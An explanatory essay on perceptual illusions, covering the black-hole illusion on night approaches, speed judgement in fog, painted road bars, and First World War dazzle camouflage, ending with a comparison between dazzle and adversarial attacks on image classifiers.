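A pilot who holds the angle at 0.69° flies a curve that dips below the proper path. At 2 km from the runway, the aircraft is only 40 m higher than the runway, and a low hill could be in the way.

Another explanation is that pilots misjudge distance. *Perception of Perspective Angles* argues that people greatly underestimate depth when their only cues are converging lines, such as the edges of a runway. An aircraft 262 m high and 5 km from the runway is on a 3° path. If the runway looks only 4 km away, the path seems to be 3.7°, so the pilot thinks the aircraft is too high and descends.

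These explanations differ on which runways are dangerous. *A comparative evaluation of hypotheses to explain the black hole* notes that the constant-angle explanation predicts a stronger illusion for short runways, while several others predict a stronger one for long runways. In the example, halving the runway's length would lower the aircraft at 5 km from 161 m to 148 m. Gibb, Schvaneveldt and Gray, in *Visual Misperception in Aviation*, had 20 pilots fly simulated approaches and found the typical sagging path with a long, narrow runway. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a narrow runway causes an illusion of its own.

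The apparent slant of a runway's edges depends on the ratio of its width to the pilot's height above it. The edges of a runway 30 m wide seen from a height of 70 m appear to converge at the same angle as those of one 45 m wide seen from 105 m. A pilot used to the wider runway who tries to reproduce its familiar shape when landing on the narrower one will fly at two-thirds of the proper height.

A sloping runway has a similar effect. If the runway rises by 1°, a pilot on a correct 3° path sees its surface at an angle of 4°, so the approach looks too steep. If the pilot descends until the surface appears at the usual 3°, the aircraft ends up on a 2° path, and 2 km from the runway it is at 70 m instead of 105 m. A runway that slopes downward makes pilots fly too high.

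### Kraft's simulator study

After several airliner accidents in the 1960s, the Boeing engineers Conrad Kraft and Charles Elworth built a simulator for night visual approaches and had the company's senior instructors fly it. Most of those who did not keep checking their altimeter and glide-slope information flew far too low and crashed short of the runway. Inexperience can't explain the error, since the instructors had more than 10,000 hours of flight time, according to Fear of Landing's *Descending into Illusion*. The illusion also persists in pilots who know about it, so AVweb sees no use in training people not to experience it.

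It is harder to say how many real accidents the illusion causes, because investigators can't measure what a pilot saw. *Black Hole Illusion in Aviation* (Teifer, Sikora and Paraskevas, 2023) reports that approach and landing take up 16% of flight time but account for 44% of fatal accidents. It cites a Flight Safety Foundation study that attributed 21% of 76 approach and landing accidents and incidents to disorientation or visual illusions. That figure covers all such illusions, not only the black-hole illusion.

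### A separate signal for the angle

Airports counter the error with lights that show the approach angle directly. A common system, the precision approach path indicator, has four lamps in a row beside the runway. Each lamp looks white from above a set angle and red from below it. For a 3° path, the usual settings are 2.5°, 2.83°, 3.17° and 3.5°:

| Aircraft's angle | Lights the pilot sees | Height at 5 km |
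|---|---|---|
| Above 3.5° | Four white | Above 306 m |
| 3.17° to 3.5° | Three white, one red | 277 to 306 m |
| 2.83° to 3.17° | Two white, two red | 247 to 277 m |
| 2.5° to 2.83° | One white, three red | 218 to 247 m |
| Below 2.5° | Four red | Below 218 m |

The pilot in the first example, 161 m up at 5 km, would see four red lights. The lights work because the pilot can read the angle from them without judging the runway's distance, width or slope. The runway itself looks the same with or without them.

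Runway lights that indicate the glide path require the pilot to tell red from white. On July 26, 2002, a FedEx Boeing 727 (Flight 1478) crashed into trees short of the runway at Tallahassee, Florida, during a visual approach before dawn. All three crew members survived. The lights were working, and the land below was largely dark. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain and first officer had failed to establish and maintain a proper glide path. It listed as contributing factors fatigue, poor monitoring, departures from company procedures, and the color vision deficiency of the first officer, who was flying. The Board did not name an illusion as the cause, so the accident is a better example of how the lights can fail as a safeguard than of how an illusion affects pilots.

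### Visual and inner-ear illusions

Pilots also suffer illusions that don't come from vision. The inner ear senses gravity and acceleration together and can't always separate them. *Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity as a Novel Neurophysiological Biomarker of Autonomic Symptoms* describes the somatogravic illusion, in which a sudden forward acceleration in level flight feels as if the nose were pitching up. A pilot who trusts the feeling pushes the nose down. An acceleration of 2 meters per second squared tilts the total force on the body backward by about 11.5 degrees, as a real climb at that angle would.

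The review *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (2026) explains that pilots normally use what they see to override unreliable signals from the body, and that darkness, dust or cloud can remove this check. Pilots can also misread the view, for instance by taking a sloping bank of cloud for the horizon. *Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload* (2025) reproduced this illusion in a simulator by slowly tilting a cloud layer by 6 degrees while pilots tried to fly level above it. An artificial horizon on the instrument panel helps with both kinds of illusion, because it relies on neither the view outside nor the pilot's inner ear.

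### Speed in fog

For years, the standard example of a dangerous road illusion was that fog makes a car seem slower. In 1998, Robert Snowden and colleagues reported that people in a driving simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier. This matched the laboratory finding that faint patterns seem to move more slowly, which Weiss and colleagues explained with a prior for slow speeds.

Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, pointed out that studies of this kind had reduced contrast equally at all distances, as a dirty windshield does. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, because more water droplets lie between the driver and distant objects.

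They compared the two kinds of haze at the same overall contrast. In one experiment, 12 experienced drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes and judged which was faster. The clear reference scene moved at 40, 60 or 90 km/h. In another, ten other drivers tried to hold those speeds without a speedometer. The table gives averages over the three speeds:

| Visibility | Speed that looked equal to the clear scene | Speed people drove |
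|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform haze | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Severe uniform haze | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

A scene in severe fog had to move at only 41.7 km/h to look as fast as the clear one. Fog therefore made the scene look faster, and people drove more slowly. Uniform haze had the opposite effect, which confirms the older result but not its application to fog.

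Pretto and colleagues attributed the difference to where in the visual field the contrast remains. Fog hides the distant road in the center of the view and leaves the nearby road visible at the edges. This might matter because fog then removes mostly slow motion. At 72 km/h, a driver whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road sees the surface 5 m ahead move through the visual field at about 52 degrees per second, and the surface 50 m ahead at about half a degree per second.

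To test their explanation, the researchers created an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones. Ten new drivers averaged 67.9 km/h with clear visibility, 53.1 km/h in fog and 104.4 km/h in anti-fog. Both kinds of fog reduced overall contrast by the same amount, so this is strong evidence that the distribution of contrast affects driving speed.

The results conflict with the Bayesian explanation less than they seem to. Uniform haze raised the just noticeable difference in speed by about 40%, whereas fog left it unchanged. If a prior for slow speeds has more influence when measurements are noisy, it should make speed look lower in haze but not in fog. But the prior can't explain why speed looks higher in fog than in clear air. The effect of haze on precision is also uncertain, since *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired* describes one driving study in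 which low contrast made speeds harder to tell apart and another in which it did not.

Real drivers have speedometers and reasons to be careful, so the simulator results don't directly predict how fast they drive. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* found that average speed dropped slightly, to about 70 miles per hour, during one foggy period recorded by road sensors. Yet Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident, and describes an 87-vehicle pile-up on a Canadian highway in 1999.

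Drivers can slow down and still be going too fast to stop within the distance they can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 75 m to stop from 85.1 km/h and 57 m from 70.9 km/h. Neither speed is safe if the driver can see only 50 m. Errors in judging distance may add to the danger. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* reports that people tend to overestimate distances in fog, which would help explain why they follow other cars too closely.

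### Large and small vehicles

A vehicle's size can also distort how people judge its speed or arrival time. In 1985 Herschel Leibowitz suggested that trains look slower than they are because they are so large, which could tempt drivers to cross in front of them. In 2005 Mark Horswill and colleagues found that people expected motorcycles approaching head-on to arrive later than cars that were due at the same time.

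The motorcycle error may arise because a narrow object's image grows more slowly. At a distance of 60 m and a speed of 15 m/s, the image of a car 1.8 m wide grows by 0.43 degrees per second, and that of a motorcycle 0.6 m wide by 0.14. Both will arrive in 4 seconds. An observer could find that time by dividing the width of the image by its rate of growth, but one who relied on the rate of growth alone would think the motorcycle was less of a threat. The direction of the error depends on the view and the judgment, so a rule such as "large vehicles look slow" is too simple.

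### Painted bars that slow drivers

Road engineers have used an illusion to protect drivers. They paint bars across the road that get closer together toward a bend or roundabout. At a steady 80 km/h, bars 7 m apart pass about 3 times a second, and bars 3 m apart pass about 7 times a second, so drivers feel as if they are speeding up. To keep the bars passing at the original rate, a driver would have to slow to 34 km/h.

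British engineers began using these yellow bars in the 1970s, after experiments by the psychologist Gordon Denton. A 1981 accident study by the British government's road laboratory reported 57% fewer speed-related accidents at the marked sites. In 2006, city engineers in Chicago painted such bars on a sharp bend of Lake Shore Drive. Over the next six months, they counted 36% fewer crashes than in the same months a year before.

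The Chicago comparison is weak evidence, because it covers a single bend and engineers usually choose sites with bad records. If a bend averages 10 crashes a year and engineers paint it after a year with 15, a return to the average would look as if the paint had cut crashes by a third. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the illusion, because bright bars across a road also warn drivers. Evenly spaced bars might therefore slow drivers too, and if they worked equally well, the gaps would not need to narrow.

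### How a torpedo is aimed

In the First World War, a submarine captain had to aim at the place where a ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, describe a German torpedo that ran at 35 knots, fast enough to need about a minute to cover a kilometer. The captain therefore estimated the ship's speed and its course relative to the line of sight, and aimed ahead of it by an angle β:

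sin β = (ship speed / torpedo speed) × sin α.

Here α is the target angle, which is 0° for a ship heading straight toward the submarine, 90° for one crossing at right angles and 180° for one heading straight away. The ship's distance does not appear in the formula, so misjudging it doesn't affect the aim if the ship is in range.

If a captain fires a torpedo at a 100 m long ship that is 1,000 m away and crossing at right angles at 12 knots, the correct lead is about 20 degrees. If the captain thinks the ship's speed is 14 knots, the lead is 23.6 degrees, and the torpedo crosses the track 62 m ahead of the ship's middle, missing the bow by 12 m.

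Errors in course matter more at some angles than at others. If the captain misjudges the crossing ship's course by 15°, sin α hardly changes, and the torpedo strikes only 12 m behind the middle. If a ship approaches at a target angle of 45° and the captain judges it to be 60°, the torpedo passes just ahead of the bow. Camouflage that distorted the apparent course could therefore save some ships, but would do little for one seen from the side.

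### Wilkinson's proposal

Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. That April, the British marine artist Norman Wilkinson, then a naval lieutenant, had the idea of painting ships to break up their form and confuse submarine officers about their course. He reasoned that a ship could not be hidden, as he recalls in a passage quoted in Liverpool Biennial's *Designed to Dazzle*. In a letter to Rear Admiral Clement Greatorex that July, Wilkinson (1917) proposed using extreme contrasts of color and shape, with a different pattern on each ship and each side of a ship so that the enemy could not get used to any of them.

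The zoologist John Graham Kerr had proposed something similar in 1914. He recommended breaking up a ship's surface with strongly contrasting patches, like those of the zebra and giraffe. The navy applied his scheme haphazardly and dropped it in 1915. Murphy and Bellamy (2009) conclude in *The Dazzling Zoologist* that Kerr influenced ship camouflage more than historians usually allow.

Wilkinson's team painted small models and judged them by eye. The Australian National Maritime Museum's *Dazzle ship models* (2014) describes a theater where they turned each model on a table and viewed it through a periscope under different lighting. By the end of the war, about 4,000 British merchant ships and 400 naval vessels carried dazzle patterns.

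### What the losses show

We can't tell from the wartime figures whether dazzle paint worked. Lovell and colleagues give the number of Allied ships sunk, damaged or captured as 1,523 in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. Losses more than doubled in 1917, when dazzle was introduced, but submarine activity had tripled. Losses fell by more than half in 1918, but ships had begun sailing in escorted convoys in mid-1917.

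During the war, the Admiralty tried to find out whether dazzle painting worked. warshipsresearch's *British Committee of Dazzle-Painting appointed in April 1918* (2026), based on archive files, describes a small committee that was to examine the results each month and decide whether they justified the time and labor. It finished its report on July 31, 1918. According to Murphy and Bellamy, it found little effect on the rate of attacks but an important effect on the morale of merchant crews. The committee could not isolate the effect of the paint because, as Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) point out in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, changes of color scheme coincided with differences in ship size and with other changes in naval practice.

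American authorities were more enthusiastic and often cited the statistic that only 1% of their dazzle-painted ships had sunk. To tell whether the paint helped, we would also need to know what percentage of similar ships without it sank on the same routes.

### Blodgett's experiment

Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the first measurements in *Ship Camouflage* (1919). He used a camouflage theater with painted canvas belts for the sea and sky, a fog device and a periscope. Six observers turned a dial to show the course of each model ship. They judged 12 designs, each at two angles and against four skies. Many designs used forced perspective, in which a pattern shrinks toward the bow so that the bow seems to turn away from the viewer. Blodgett thought that an error of 15 degrees would completely upset a submarine's aim. Some of the observers' average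 errors exceeded 60 degrees, while plain gray and black ships seemed to produce almost none.

Meese and Strong (2025) reanalyzed Blodgett's data in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*. They removed 40 of the 288 tabulated results, mostly because Blodgett had subtracted wrongly or the error exceeded 90 degrees, which often meant that the observer had confused bow and stern. More fundamentally, they found that Blodgett had averaged the size of the errors without regard to direction, so any kind of error would have counted as a success for the paint.

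When Meese and Strong took direction into account, they found two effects. A forced-perspective pattern should make the bow appear to twist away from the viewer, whatever the ship's course. But observers also tended to see every ship as closer to broadside than it was. Meese and Strong call this the horizon effect, because the ship's apparent course is drawn toward the horizon. Both effects make the bow appear to turn away from the viewer when the ship is approaching, but they oppose each other when it is going away.

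The average error was 31.4 degrees for ships coming toward the viewer and 18.0 degrees for ships going away. Half the sum gives the horizon effect and half the difference gives the twist:

(31.4 + 18.0) / 2 = 24.7°, and (31.4 − 18.0) / 2 = 6.7°.

Leaving out one design without a clear forced perspective raises the twist to about 7 degrees. Most of the error that Blodgett attributed to dazzle was therefore a horizon effect. Estimates for individual designs were imprecise, but all 12 showed a twist in the expected direction, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times.

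This conflicts with Blodgett's results for gray and black ships, which should also have shown the horizon effect. He did not record who judged them or at what angles. Meese and Strong therefore edited six of his photographs to replace the dazzle with gray, and had 16 people judge both versions. The horizon effect was 19.4 degrees in each. Dazzle made the bow appear turned away by only about 3 degrees more than gray did. The photographs were not ideal for measuring twist, but they are good evidence that the horizon effect, the larger error, occurs without dazzle.

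The horizon effect seems to be a reasonable guess under uncertainty. A ship turned 20 degrees from broadside still shows 94% of its length, and from far away its outline is almost the same whether it has turned toward the viewer or away. An observer who can't tell which minimizes their average error by guessing "broadside". Camouflage experts had mistaken this ordinary bias for the effect of their designs, an error the researchers called "deceiving the deceivers", as quoted in The Orkney News' *Dazzle with an additional twist* (2025).

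### When dazzle helps the submarine

Lovell and colleagues had found the same two effects in an online experiment before the reanalysis. Sixteen people judged the course of a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in plain gray and in five patterns. The strongest twist, about 10 degrees, came from a grid of circles that the researchers had designed to produce it. The liner's wartime pattern produced only about 1 degree more twist than gray. The horizon effect was at least three times as large as the twist in every condition, and it was largest for the gray ship. People with more sailing experience showed a smaller horizon effect.

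This makes the value of dazzle depend on the captain and on the ship's course. Return to the 100 m ship at 12 knots, and suppose that an experienced captain has a horizon effect of 10 degrees and that the paint adds a twist of 7:

| Target angle | Plain ship | Dazzled ship |
|---|---|---|
| 45° (coming closer) | Looks like 55°; torpedo 44 m ahead of the middle: hit | Looks like 62°; 68 m ahead: miss |
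| 135° (going away) | Looks like 125°; torpedo 80 m ahead of the middle: miss | Looks like 132°; 25 m ahead: hit |

The paint protects the approaching ship, but it makes the departing one easier to hit by cancelling most of the captain's error. Lovell and colleagues therefore dispute the Admiralty's conclusion that dazzle could not possibly help a submarine. In their simulated attacks, the patterns gave little or no overall benefit compared with gray, though a strong twist did help long, fast ships attacked from far away by captains with a small horizon effect.

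Neither analysis measured whether dazzle made judgments more variable or made ships harder to identify. A captain who misidentified a ship might also assume the wrong speed, so dazzle could have worked in ways these experiments did not test.

### Dazzle and apparent speed

Dazzle camouflage can change apparent speed directly, but probably not at sea. Scott-Samuel and colleagues had people compare the speeds of patterned and plain rectangles crossing a screen. High-contrast zigzags and checks looked about 7% slower than a plain rectangle when they moved at 20 degrees per second. They found no reliable effect at 3.3 degrees per second, at low contrast or with simple stripes.

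Seen from a kilometer away, a 100 m ship at top speed moves at only 0.7 degrees per second. The effect is more relevant on land. The fast rectangles corresponded to a Land Rover driving at 90 km/h, 70 m from the viewer. A rocket-propelled grenade takes about half a second to cover that distance, and the vehicle moves 12.5 m in that time. A 7% error in speed would put the grenade about 90 cm behind the point of aim.

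### Dazzle as an adversarial attack

Dazzle is more like an adversarial attack than any accidental illusion is. Someone designed the pattern to make a particular observer misjudge the ship's course, and an observer who did so wasted a torpedo and perhaps lost a chance to escape. The correct answer also stayed the same, since paint doesn't change a ship's course. Wilkinson's rule that every ship should look different even countered a possible defense, because a crew that learned one pattern would gain little against the next.

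But the paint had to be plainly visible, because it relied on strong contrasts seen at a distance. It therefore resembles an adversarial patch more than a faint perturbation. The designers also had no gradient to follow. They tested the patterns on their own eyes instead of the enemy's, which is reasonable if people share the illusion. However, they had no gray models for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the paint from the horizon effect. An attacker who tests a perturbation on a classifier avoids this mistake by first recording the classifier's output for the unaltered image.

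Dazzle has also misled a recognition algorithm. In a 2016 study that Lovell and colleagues describe, Willem Bekers and colleagues trained the algorithm on computer models of unpainted ships. In bright weather, its accuracy on two test ships fell from 72% to 56% when they were painted in dazzle. Image models have since become much better at recognizing objects in unfamiliar conditions, as the later results on ImageNet-A show, and adding painted ships to the training set would be an obvious remedy. However, the algorithm misidentified the type of ship, whereas Wilkinson mainly wanted to hide where the ship was going.
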